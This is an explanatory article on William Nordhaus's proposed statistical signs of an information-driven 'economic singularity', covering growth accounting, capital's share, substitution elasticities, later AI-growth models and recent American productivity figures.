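# Economic signs of rapid information-driven growth: productivity, capital's share, computing capital and wages

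## The hypothesis and the statistics used to test it

An economic singularity is a hypothetical point after which information technology makes economic growth rise sharply and keep rising. The term in this sense comes from William Nordhaus, a Yale economist. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) took up a prediction, then circulating mostly among computer scientists, that computers and software would lift growth far above its historical rate. He asked which signs of this would appear first in national statistics. He revised the paper twice under the same title, as Nordhaus (2017) and, for the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, as Nordhaus (2021).

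Computer scientists had used "singularity" for the moment when machines surpass people at nearly every intellectual task, including the design of better machines. Nordhaus defined it by economic growth alone, so economists can look for it without first agreeing on how intelligent machines are. In his hypothesis, progress in computing crosses some boundary, after which "an ever-increasing pace of improvements cascade through the economy". He put the boundary at growth above 20% a year, which is a convention, since growth in his model rises smoothly through that rate. An economy growing that fast doubles in under four years. American private business outside farming grew 2.6% in 2025, and at that rate it would take 27 years to double.

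Growth in the whole economy is an average of growth in its parts, weighted by what people spend on each, so fast progress in computing doesn't by itself show that a singularity is approaching. If computing makes up 2% of output and grows 50% a year, it adds one percentage point to total growth, which is a lot by normal standards but far from a singularity. For computing to drive growth in the whole economy, its share of output has to rise too, which is why several of Nordhaus's signs are shares rather than growth rates.

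Nordhaus described the 2015 paper as "not a tract for or against Singularity". He wanted tests that other people could rerun to "keep a running scoreboard" of whether the economy was stagnating, accelerating or growing steadily in between. Stagnation was a serious possibility, since the economic historian Robert Gordon had argued that fundamental inventions were becoming scarcer and growth would slow. Nordhaus's own view was that the singularity is not near, but he intended the tests to stay in use, and others have continued them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates a scoreboard derived from his every month.

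The 2015 paper has six signs on the production side of the economy:

| Sign | Predicted direction |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Rises |
| Capital's share of income | Rises, eventually towards 100% |
| Price of capital goods, relative to output or wages | Falls faster and faster |
| Capital-output ratio, in real terms | Rises faster and faster |
| Information capital (computers, communications equipment, software) as a share of all capital | Rises, eventually towards 100% |
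| Wage growth | Rises |

These signs differ in how much they can prove. Productivity growth is the most direct consequence of the hypothesis, but it can speed up for many other reasons, and Nordhaus regarded capital's share as the cleaner diagnostic. Capital's share should also move earlier, because in his simulation growth passes 20% a year only after capital takes about 80% of all income. The capital-output ratio is the only sign whose direction is disputed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab leaves it out, reasoning that the ratio might rise at first, if capital accumulates before automation raises output much, but would fall later as each unit of capital produced more and more.

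Nordhaus also changed the list of tests in the 2017 revision. He moved the data on capital prices and wages to an appendix and added two other tests, one for productivity growth that the official figures miss and one for how easily capital can replace labour. The second is more a condition for a singularity than a symptom of one. A seventh test in the 2015 paper was whether households spend a growing share of their money on the things whose prices fall fastest. In American data going back to 1929 they mostly did not, and by 2017 Nordhaus had concluded that only substitution in production could make growth unbounded.

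### Splitting growth into its sources

Most of the signs rely on a method called growth accounting. In a made-up example, an island produces $100 million of goods in a year. Employers pay $60 million of that in wages and benefits, and the remaining $40 million goes to the owners of buildings, machines and software. The labour share is therefore 60% and the capital share is 40%. Official statisticians usually calculate the capital share the same way, by subtracting workers' pay from the total, so it includes everything not counted as workers' pay.

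The next year the island's output grows 3% after inflation, and hours worked grow 1%. Growth accounting multiplies the growth of each input by that input's share of income. The reasoning is that in a competitive market an input earns roughly what it adds to production, so its share of income measures how much output responds to it. Whatever growth the inputs cannot account for is total factor productivity, or TFP (older sources, including Nordhaus, often say "multifactor productivity"). The same 3% can come about in quite different ways:

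| | Island with better methods | Island with more machines |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of capital | 4% | 6% |
| Growth of hours | 1% | 1% |
| Capital's contribution (0.4 × growth of capital) | 1.6 points | 2.4 points |
| Labour's contribution (0.6 × growth of hours) | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| TFP (the remainder) | 0.8 points | 0 |
| Output growth | 3% | 3% |
| Growth of output per hour | 2% | 2% |

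Labour productivity (real output per hour worked) grows 2% on both islands. On the second island TFP does not grow, and each worker produces more only because they have more equipment, which economists call capital deepening. A boom in data-centre construction could therefore raise labour productivity for years without anyone using capital and labour more efficiently.

The two islands are also easy to confuse. Suppose the second island's statisticians count its new computers but miss part of the improvement in them, and so record capital growth of 4% instead of 6%. Their accounts will then match the first island's exactly, but 0.8 points of the TFP growth they show will really be the contribution of unmeasured capital. In a Federal Reserve staff note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn that official figures may similarly attribute AI's gains to TFP when they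 belong to capital deepening, or the reverse. Nordhaus based his test for missing productivity on the same logic. If statisticians were badly underestimating the improvement in information technology, industries that buy a lot of it, such as airlines, should show unusually fast TFP growth.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) uses much the same accounting as the island example, but it also adjusts hours for the age, education and sex of the workforce, since an hour from an experienced engineer is a different input from an hour from a trainee. In 2025 hours in private nonfarm business grew 0.4%, and the shift towards better-paid kinds of worker raised labour input growth to 1.1%. Capital input grew 2.7%. Weighted together, the inputs grew 1.7% and output grew 2.6%, so TFP grew 0.8% after rounding. Labour productivity rose 2.2%, of which 0.9 percentage points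 came from more capital per hour and 0.4 from changes in the makeup of the workforce.

TFP is a remainder, so it reflects more than technology. The Bureau lists economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms among the things that can change it. Booms and slumps change it too. If the island's factories add a night shift, output rises while the stock of machines stays the same, so measured TFP goes up even though technology has not improved.

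### How easily capital replaces labour

The elasticity of substitution determines whether computing's share of an economy's costs becomes dominant or negligible as computing gets cheaper. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.

Suppose the cost of using machines on the island falls 10% relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 12.5% more machinery for each hour of work. The quantity rises by more than the price falls, so spending on machines grows by about 2.5% relative to the wage bill. Bookkeeping might be like this, because cheap accounting software lets a firm do without some of its clerks. If the elasticity is 0.75, firms use only about 7.5% more machinery per hour, and spending on machines shrinks by about 2.5% relative to wages. Road haulage with human drivers is closer to this case, because a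 firm can buy cheaper lorries but still needs a driver for each one. If the elasticity is exactly one, the two effects cancel and the shares do not change.

In general, the ratio of the two shares changes each year by roughly (σ − 1) times the rate at which the relative price falls, where σ is the elasticity. These changes compound, so after ten years of 10% annual price falls, the island's capital share would go from 40% to about 46% in the first case and to about 34% in the second. Nordhaus does a similar calculation for information-processing equipment, whose share was about 2.0% in 2000 and whose relative price fell about 10% a year. An elasticity of 1.25 implies a share of 2.6% a decade later, which is almost exactly what happened.

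The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole remains unsettled. Nordhaus reviewed earlier work and found estimates on both sides of one, the value at which the theory's prediction reverses. They included 0.7 for American manufacturing, from Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, and about 1.25 across many countries, from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman. Nordhaus's own regressions for American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2014 gave 1.08 when he assumed that technical change favoured neither input, and 0.66 when he allowed for a steady drift in technology towards one of them. The assumption matters because capital per worker and capital's share could rise together either because substitution is easy or because technology is shifting towards capital on its own, and national totals do not separate the two.

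### Money values and real quantities

Some of the signs use sums of money and others use quantities, and errors affect them differently. A nominal figure is an amount of money in the prices of the time. Statisticians turn it into a real figure, which measures quantity, by dividing it by a price index that tracks what the same goods would cost from year to year. This works well for bread, but computers keep changing, so their index has to follow the price of a constant amount of performance, known as a quality-adjusted price.

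Suppose the island invests $20 million a year, half of it in computers, and this year's computers do twice the work of last year's for the same money. The quality-adjusted price of computers has halved, so real investment in them has doubled. If the statisticians notice only part of the improvement and record a price fall of 25%, they will report that real investment in computers grew by a third instead of 100%. Computers' share of investment spending is half in both years however the statisticians measure quality, because they can calculate it from the dollar amounts without a price index.

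For this reason Nordhaus thought the two share tests, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital, were perhaps the most useful of his six. Errors in price indexes most distort productivity and real wage growth, because both measures divide a money amount by the price of output. The price of capital goods and the capital-output ratio fall in between, because they compare capital with output and computers count in both, so part of any error cancels.

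He called the share tests "largely immune", and the word "largely" matters more for information capital. The capital stock includes equipment that firms bought years ago, and statisticians need a price index to estimate what it would cost today. If they understate how quickly computer prices fall, they overvalue old machines and overstate the information share. Firms replace computers quickly, which limits the error.

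### Who publishes the American figures

The Bureau of Economic Analysis produces the national accounts, which report gross domestic product, investment and prices each quarter and the value of the capital stock by type of asset once a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines output and investment from those accounts with its own data on hours. It publishes labour productivity about five weeks after each quarter ends; *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave the first figures for April to June on 6 August. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its main release on total factor productivity each March. That release uses six broad classes of asset for the newest year, compared with 90 for earlier years, so the contribution of computers or software to growth in 2025 will not be available until a later release.

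A third series is the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's quarterly *Total Factor Productivity*. The bank tries to correct for the night-shift problem by adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. The adjustment is an estimate, but it makes the series a better guide to technology over short periods than the unadjusted remainder. None of these sources reports AI separately, so Soto and colleagues had to approximate its part in growth by adding up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment and then allowing for imports. Those categories also include plenty of spending unrelated to AI.

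All three institutions revise what they publish, sometimes by a lot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put labour productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 2.8%, then cut it to 1.8% within weeks (RTTNews, *U.S. Labor Productivity Jumps Much Less Than Previously Estimated In Q4*, 2026). Revisions to output also change the productivity figures. When the Bureau of Economic Analysis lowered its estimate of growth in early 2026 from 2.0% to 1.6%, productivity was revised down as well (Quartz, 2026). Other revisions are upward. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) raised TFP growth in private business for 2024 by 0.2 points to 1.5%, and the following March's release put it at 1.6%. A single quarter of fast productivity growth is poor evidence of an acceleration, since the cut to the last quarter of 2025 was larger than TFP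 growth for the whole of that year.

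## Why growth theory predicts these signs

Nordhaus took his signs from a small growth model, so they are only as reliable as its assumptions. The model's forerunner is work from 1965 by Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of computer science. Simon wrote that computers would within his own time do anything a person could do, yet he expected no great acceleration in productivity. According to Nordhaus, Simon's mistake was to assume that capital's share of income would stay roughly constant, which meant that nearly all the gains would go to workers. The results are completely different if that share can change.

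### A model with one improving input

The model has two inputs, labour (L) and capital (K), and a single product that people can either consume or turn into more capital. Output is

Y = F(AK, L)

where F has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output. A measures the quality of capital. When A doubles, each machine does the work of two, which economists call capital-augmenting progress. Nordhaus let A grow at a constant rate h and labour at a constant rate n. People save and invest a constant fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year, so capital grows at the rate

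g(K) = sY/K − δ

Output growth is a weighted average of the growth of the two inputs, with capital's share of income (α) as the weight on capital:

g(Y) = α[h + g(K)] + (1 − α)n

This is the same sum as in the island example, except that better machines count here as extra capital instead of TFP. When effective capital (AK) outgrows labour, the ratio of capital's share (α) to labour's share grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the gap between their growth rates, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If effective capital keeps outgrowing labour, capital's share therefore rises in the long run if σ is above one and falls if σ is below one.

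If σ is below one, capital's share shrinks towards zero. Machines become plentiful while workers remain scarce, so adding more machines raises output by almost nothing. Output growth falls to n, the growth rate of labour, and output per person stops rising. Computers keep improving at rate h, but Nordhaus writes that the improvement becomes "irrelevant to the economy".

If σ is exactly one, α never changes. The two equations then imply that output and capital settle at the same constant growth rate, n + αh/(1 − α), rather than accelerating. With constant labour and h of 10%, output grows 6.7% a year if capital's share is 40% and 0.5% a year if it is 5%.

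If σ is above one, capital's share climbs towards 100% and labour stops mattering as a constraint. Output becomes proportional to effective capital, Y = cAK, where c is a constant. Output per unit of capital (Y/K) then rises at the rate h, and setting α to one in the growth equation gives

g(Y) = h + s(Y/K) − δ

The middle term grows exponentially, so the growth rate rises without limit in this model. Suppose people save 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, h is 10% and Y/K has reached 0.5. Output is then growing 15% a year. Y/K doubles about every seven years, so growth reaches 25% after seven years, 45% after 14 and 85% after 21.

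Growth accelerates in the model because more of the economy comes to depend on capital, which improves at a constant 10% a year. Capital is itself made from output, so each improvement also makes it easier to build more capital. *Failed Singularity Model*, a reply to Nordhaus on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that growth speeds up "even though the rate of innovation never changes".

Most of the six signs follow from this third case. Productivity growth rises because output accelerates while labour does not. Capital's share rises toward 100%. The price of a given amount of effective capital falls relative to output, and as information capital displaces other kinds, the price of capital as a whole eventually falls at the same pace. Wages rise because workers are still slightly useful alongside an enormous stock of machines. The direction of the output-capital ratio, Y/K, is harder to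 predict. It rises if K is the number of machines, but statisticians try to adjust that number for quality.

### The simulation and what drives it

Nordhaus found the third result surprising enough to check numerically. He held labour constant, let capital improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were growing 200% a year, although workers received only a tiny share of total income.

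The simulation's most important assumption is that the elasticity is 1.25 for the whole period, which implies that machines have always been good substitutes for people and always will be.

The model also makes a less obvious assumption about what counts as capital. Nordhaus treated only information capital as K and, in his phrase, swept "all other capital into labor". Factories, lorries and office blocks are therefore grouped with the people who work in them. This simplifies the algebra, but it means that the share approaching 100% in the model is that of information capital, while his test uses the income of all capital. If software replaced factories as readily as it replaced clerks, the model's prediction could come true while the total capital share barely moved. The total could also rise for reasons unrelated to computers, such as higher rents.

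Capital's starting share of income also affects the timing. With a saving rate of 20% and 5% depreciation, growth in the same equations passes 20% a year after about 50 years if capital starts with 35% of income, and about a century later than that if it starts with 5%. The lower starting share fits the model's own definitions better, because information capital is a small part of all capital. Nordhaus added in the 2017 revision that if capital grows more slowly, the explosion still comes, but much later.

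The model also leaves out natural resources, which might run short. Nordhaus answered this objection with the history of computing. ENIAC, a 1940s computer, used roughly ten trillion times as much energy per operation as a 2015 desktop, so in principle the need for physical inputs can fall as fast as output rises. This is good evidence about computation but weaker evidence about housing or food.

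### Spending that shifts towards cheaper goods

Cheap computing could also raise growth through what people buy. Nordhaus imagined an economy with two products, information and handicrafts, which firms make from a single input. Productivity grows at rate h₁ in information and h₂ in handicrafts. Competition passes these gains on to customers, so each product's price falls relative to wages at the rate its productivity grows. Total consumption grows at the average of h₁ and h₂, weighted by each product's share of spending.

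The weights can shift toward either sector. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts changes at about (σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂) a year, where σ now measures how readily households switch between the two. If households don't switch much, the slow sectors take a growing share of spending and lower average growth. The economist William Baumol described this effect, known as the cost disease. Nordhaus used the term "Baumol's cost euphoria" for the opposite case, in which spending shifts toward the fast sectors and raises average growth.

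His computer example, in which σ is 1.25 and the share rises from 2.0% to 2.6% in ten years, shows how little this adds to growth. Information productivity grows 10% a year and handicraft productivity does not grow, so information adds 0.20 percentage points (2.0% of 10%) to consumption growth at the start and 0.26 points ten years later. The working paper reports total growth rising from 1.20% to 1.26%, which would require productivity in both sectors to grow an extra 1% a year, contrary to the stated assumptions. The increase is 0.06 points either way.

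This process is slow. At the same pace, information would take about 155 years to reach half of all spending, and growth would then be 5% a year. Average growth could also never exceed 10%, the rate of the faster sector. Nordhaus came to rule out a demand-side singularity because the economy's single input grows at its own pace whatever people buy. The gains therefore do not compound as they do in the supply-side model, where better computers help to make more computers.

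He tested the demand side with American data on up to 90 categories of consumer spending between 1929 and 2013. For each period, he regressed the change in spending on a category on the change in its relative price. A positive coefficient means that spending rises where prices rise, which happens when households do not easily switch to other goods. One minus the coefficient gives the implied price elasticity.

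| Period | Coefficient | t-statistic | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1948 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 1948–1969 | 0.90 | 2.59 | 0.10 |
| 1969–1990 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| 1990–2013 | −0.17 | −1.58 | 1.17 |
| All four periods pooled | 0.19 | 2.10 | 0.81 |

The pooled result points towards stagnation and is statistically significant (a t-statistic of about two). Only the estimate for the latest period has the sign that would support the euphoria case, and it is too imprecise to rely on. The effect on growth is also small. Nordhaus calculated that shifts in spending took about 0.1 percentage points a year off consumption growth for 12 well-measured industries, which made up about a third of GDP. Excluding petrol, the reduction was 0.015 points.

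The test result is negative, but Nordhaus noted a gap in the test. A single product with a collapsing price could take over household budgets even if the other 89 showed no such pattern. He therefore looked separately at six groups of information goods and services. Their combined share rose in every period while their prices fell, but the groups differed. Information equipment gained share as it got cheaper, while video equipment lost share even though its price also fell quickly. Internet access gained by far the most, though much of that must reflect households buying it for the first time.

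### When machines replace workers in only part of the economy

Later models keep most of this structure but change what capital can replace, and when. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, updated 2025) reviews them in a common framework. Trammell and Korinek take the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to be no higher than one today, and examine what would happen if AI pushed it above one. In Nordhaus's simulation the elasticity is high from the start, so capital's share climbs for decades before growth explodes. If the elasticity rises only once machines become good enough, capital's share could start climbing late.

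Their simplest case is perfect substitution, where a machine can do whatever a worker does and output is just the sum of what the two produce:

Y = AK + BL

B is the productivity of labour, and A is now the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Even if A never improves, machines build more machines and output grows exponentially without any more workers. If A improves, the growth rate rises too. Trammell and Korinek also looked at whether people might prevent explosive growth by saving less as they grew richer. With standard assumptions about how people trade off present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent it.

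In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI model an economy in which technology stands still, people and AI systems form one workforce, and investment can enlarge the AI part. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is again the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. Their estimate of the actual cost is also about $15,000, based on hardware prices and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs. That estimate assumes AI software as efficient as the brain, so the result shows what cheap substitutes for workers would do, not when they will arrive. The elasticity between the combined workforce and other capital is exactly one, which gives steady growth in Nordhaus's model. Growth is explosive here because investment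 can produce workers.

Natural resources limit some of these results. Trammell and Korinek add land, a stand-in for everything in fixed supply, and give it 5% of income, about the upper end of what natural resources now earn. Long-run growth is then the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can accumulate. Automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%, so the share going to those inputs falls from 67% to 5%. If technology improves 1% a year, growth rises from 1.5% to 20% and stays there. Such an economy would reach Nordhaus's threshold of 20% without the ever-rising growth that produces it in his model.

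A flat capital share does not rule out rapid growth driven by capital. Suppose that machines can replace workers in making machines, while labour and capital still earn fixed shares of the income from producing consumer goods. The capital stock then grows as fast as machines can copy themselves, and consumption also grows quickly, but workers keep the same share of income. Trammell and Korinek regard this as a special case because it requires an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of exactly one in consumer goods.

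Research is a more plausible exception. If AI automates research and development (R&D) but not ordinary production, technology can improve faster while employers still need workers, so labour probably keeps a substantial share of income. How much growth rises depends on whether new ideas get harder to find faster than automated researchers multiply. Estimates for the whole American economy suggest that they do, and that automating research alone would raise long-run growth from about a third of the population growth rate to a half. Returns to research look many times higher in semiconductors, and an economy with similar returns could see runaway growth.

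Even in the cautious case, there could be a burst of progress along the way. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software matched the efficiency of the brain. That is about the number of human researchers in the world, and the stock of chips has been doubling roughly every ten months. Conventional statistics would give little advance warning of an acceleration that began in research, so normal readings are weaker evidence against it than against the gradual acceleration that Nordhaus simulated.

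### Weak links

All these explosions depend on machines taking over something completely, whether production, research or the making of machines. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, asked what happens when machines take over tasks one by one. Output in their model requires many tasks. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, so whichever is cheaper does it. But the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. For instance, more and better software does not make up for a shortage of electricians. Such tasks are called "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit total output.

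A short formula shows how tight the limit is. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share x of GDP, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − x))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity between tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the economy just 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti also tried infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of GDP. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3 the formula gives a gain of about 19% (they print 18%). The answer is very sensitive to the elasticity: at 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples.

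These calculations assume that the set of tasks machines do stays fixed. In practice, automation adds tasks to that set, and Jones and Tonetti conclude that most past growth came from this. They estimate that machines in American private business have improved at individual tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. They also estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the TFP growth between then and 2023 would not have happened.

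The estimates depend heavily on answers from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Jones and Tonetti used it to identify which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Their figures suggest how capital's share can stay steady despite a great deal of automation. Between 1950 and 2023 the proportion of tasks done by machines rose from 33% to 81%, while capital's share was 35% in 1950, 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. Two effects worked in opposite directions. Each newly automated task moves income from workers to the owners of machines. But as machines improve, the tasks they already do get cheaper, and with an elasticity below one, firms spend a shrinking part of their budgets on those tasks.

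Jones and Tonetti then ran the model forward, with automation speeding up research as well as production. They tried three assumptions about the last few tasks:

- If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth rises for decades and then falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. Capital's share eventually drops towards zero.
- If machines get steadily closer to doing everything but never quite finish, growth rises slowly and capital's share stays near 36%.
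- If machines eventually do every task, capital's share reaches 100% and growth explodes.

The three paths look the same for about the first 75 years. Growth reaches only about 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration, so even perfect statistics today could not tell the paths apart. In a second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then starts at 4.2% instead of 2%, passes 6% by 2030 and becomes infinite around 2060. A few years of ordinary data can test this second version.

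*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives automating "the vast majority of the weak links" as the condition for faster growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a March 2026 critique of Jones and Tonetti, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to this premise. Economists see bottlenecks as a serious limit on growth, while AI researchers mostly expect AI to have a large effect within decades or even years.

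### Runaway growth with weak links

Weak links do not always prevent explosive growth. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which AI learns from data produced by work. Whenever a person or machine performs a task, the resulting data makes machines better at that task, though with diminishing returns. As machines improve, they take over more tasks, and output and data both grow.

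With a fixed stock of capital, this loop is slow in the long run. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power law, so the time each further halving takes is proportional to the time already passed. Automation can also be uneven across sectors. If software tasks generate data that mainly helps with other software tasks, machines may take over that sector before they take over the rest of the economy. Stronger learning within the software sector can further delay automation elsewhere, because it makes capital more valuable in software and draws it away from other sectors.

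The result changes when people can also invest in more capital. More capital raises output, more output creates more data, and more data makes all capital more productive. The average productivity of capital then rises with some power of output, and so does the growth rate. If the growth rate is proportional to the square root of output, for example, each doubling of output takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 20 years, infinitely many doublings fit into about 68 years, so output becomes infinite at a particular date. In Nordhaus's model, by contrast, growth becomes enormous but is finite at every date.

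Farboodi and colleagues name two differences between their model and Nordhaus's. Nordhaus assumed that capital improves at a fixed rate, while in their model the economy's own activity improves it. He also needed capital and labour to be good substitutes overall, but their model does not require this. Tasks can be strong complements, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, so that capital and labour look like poor substitutes at any moment. But a machine can completely replace a worker within each task, so labour's part shrinks as machines take over one task after another. An estimated elasticity of substitution below one would therefore not rule out this kind of growth explosion.

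This result depends on strong assumptions about data: that it never goes out of date, and that enough of it can make machines arbitrarily good at any task. Farboodi and colleagues also assume that a machine's economic value at a task rises in step with the fall in its statistical errors, which they call a substantial assumption. The most important assumption is that machines can eventually do every task. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model under that assumption, but not if people always have to do 3% of the work. So the two papers disagree less about substitution between tasks than about whether machines will ever be able to do the last tasks, and data on past automation provide little evidence about that.

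The table shows what the models predict for three of the signs. It leaves out the others, which concern information capital or the price and quantity of capital, because the later models mostly treat capital as a single input and so predict little about those signs. A dash means the source contains no clear prediction for that sign.

| Model | Productivity growth | Capital's share of income | Wages |
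|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, elasticity below one | Falls to zero | Falls towards zero | Stop growing |
| Nordhaus, elasticity of one | Constant | Constant | Grow steadily |
| Nordhaus, elasticity above one | Rises without limit | Rises towards 100% | Grow faster and faster |
| Nordhaus, demand side, easy switching | Rises to the rate of the fastest sector | – | Grow with consumption |
| Trammell and Korinek, production automated | Rises without limit | Rises towards 100% | Grow faster and faster, or stagnate under perfect substitution |
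| Trammell and Korinek, the same with scarce land | Rises to a high, steady rate | Rises to about 95% | Uncertain |
| Trammell and Korinek, only machine-making automated | Rises without limit | Can stay constant | Grow with consumption |
| Trammell and Korinek, only research automated | Anything from a modest rise to an explosion | Stays below 100% | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, cheap AI workers | Jumps above 30% | Rises, since AI workers' earnings go to their owners | – |
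| Jones and Tonetti, some tasks never automated | Rises for decades, then falls to about 0.5% | Eventually falls towards zero | Slow to about 0.5% growth |
| Jones and Tonetti, last tasks automated ever more slowly | Rises slowly | Stays near 36% | Grow with output per worker |
| Jones and Tonetti, every task automated | Explodes | Reaches 100% | – |
| Farboodi and colleagues, with investment | Explodes at a finite date | Rises towards 100% | Stagnate in the long run |

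## Productivity growth

If computing is causing explosive growth, output per hour should rise faster and faster. But recoveries, hiring freezes and data revisions also change measured productivity. Better computers can also transform an economy with little effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which economists usually treat as the measure of technology.

### How statisticians construct TFP

As a formula, the calculation from the island example is:

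g(TFP) = g(Y) − s(K) × g(K) − s(L) × g(L)

The weights s(K) and s(L) are the shares of capital and labour in total costs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics averages each share over the current and previous years, so the weights change with the economy (this is called a Törnqvist index). Capital and labour are weighted averages of many kinds of machine and worker.

The measure of labour input weights each group of workers by its share of the total wage bill. This adjustment for age, education and sex usually adds about 0.5% a year to labour input. In 2020 it added 2.8%, because the people who lost their jobs were mostly younger and less educated, which raised the average skill of the remaining workers without any individual becoming more skilled. Labour accounts for roughly 60% of costs, so without the adjustment TFP growth in 2020 would have looked about 1.7 percentage points higher.

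Measuring capital requires adding together unlike assets, such as lorries and databases. The Bureau tracks 90 types of asset in 61 groups of industries and weights each type by its rental price, which is the cost of using the asset for a year. Most firms own their equipment, so the Bureau must estimate this price. It combines the return an owner needs, the value the asset loses as it ages, and any change in the price of new assets of the same kind, then adjusts for tax.

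Suppose a firm has $1 million of servers and $1 million of buildings and needs an 8% return on both. The servers lose 20% of their value each year through ageing, and the price of equivalent new servers falls 12%, so a year's use costs 40% of their value. The buildings lose 3% through ageing but gain 1% from rising property prices, so a year's use costs 10%. Capital input weights each asset by the cost of a year's use, so a dollar of servers counts four times as much as a dollar of buildings. If the firm buys 20% more servers and no more buildings, the value of its capital grows 10%, but its capital input grows 16%.

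The heavy weight on computers makes sense because a server has to earn back its cost in a few years. With that weight, a boom in data-centre construction adds a lot to measured capital input, and the Bureau subtracts all of that addition from output growth when it calculates TFP.

### Where better machines appear

Two competent teams of statisticians could record the same technical progress as fast TFP growth or as much slower TFP growth. Suppose capital earns 40% of income and its quality improves 10% a year, while the number of machines and the hours worked stay the same. Output then grows 4% a year (40% of 10%). If the statisticians measure capital by counting machines, neither input has grown, so they record the whole 4% as TFP growth.

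If they count a machine that is 10% better as 10% more capital, capital input grows 10% and contributes 4 points to growth, which leaves no TFP growth for the firms that use the machines. The gain appears instead in the industries that make them, where the same workers and materials yield 10% more machinery each year. If those industries produce 20% of the island's output, they add 2 points to its TFP growth. If the island imports its machines, the gain counts toward the TFP of the country that makes them.

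American statisticians try to adjust for quality, which limits TFP's usefulness as a sign of a singularity. In Nordhaus's explosion, output might be growing 50% a year. If the progress came from better new machines, and statisticians measured it perfectly, TFP would grow only about 2% a year, which is the machines' 10% annual improvement multiplied by investment's 20% share of output. The rest would count as growth in capital. Labour productivity would show the explosion unmistakably, so slow labour productivity growth is better evidence against this kind of singularity than slow TFP growth.

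Industry data fit this account of where the gains appear. In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus listed TFP growth by industry from 1987 to 2014. Makers of computers and electronic products averaged 7.6% a year, while air transport, the next fastest, averaged 2.7%. Even among computer makers, growth slowed from 11.0% a year before 2000 to 4.5% afterwards.

Nordhaus used the same list for his test of missing productivity, which looks for faster TFP growth among the industries that buy computers. Of the 33 other entries, 14 sped up after 2000 and 19 slowed down. Airlines, his example of a heavy user, sped up from 2.1% to 3.2% a year, but water transport sped up by more, and trucking went from modest growth to a slight decline. The biggest improvement was in data processing and internet publishing, from −5.0% to 3.0%. This is suggestive, but a TFP decline of 5% a year in the 1990s internet industry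 reflects the difficulty of measuring its output more than it reflects its technology. Nordhaus judged the test negative, and the list supports his conclusion.

### The American record

Nordhaus's main productivity test was also negative. In the 2015 paper, he found that TFP in American private business grew 1.3% a year on average from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend. Growth picked up in the 1990s and faded after the mid-2000s. In the 2017 revision, he went back to 1890 and found that TFP growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and was much slower after 1970, the period when computers arrived in offices and homes.

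The table continues the record with the Bureau's current figures for private nonfarm business, as average annual growth rates.

| Period | TFP | Labour productivity | Output | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | 2.2% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 2024 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% | −0.1% |
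| 2025 | 0.8% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

Productivity has clearly grown faster since 2019 than in the dozen years before, but those dozen years were the weakest in the table, and growth since 2019 has not matched that of 2000–2007. Growth has not accelerated either. TFP growth almost halved between 2024 and 2025, while AI spending was rising.

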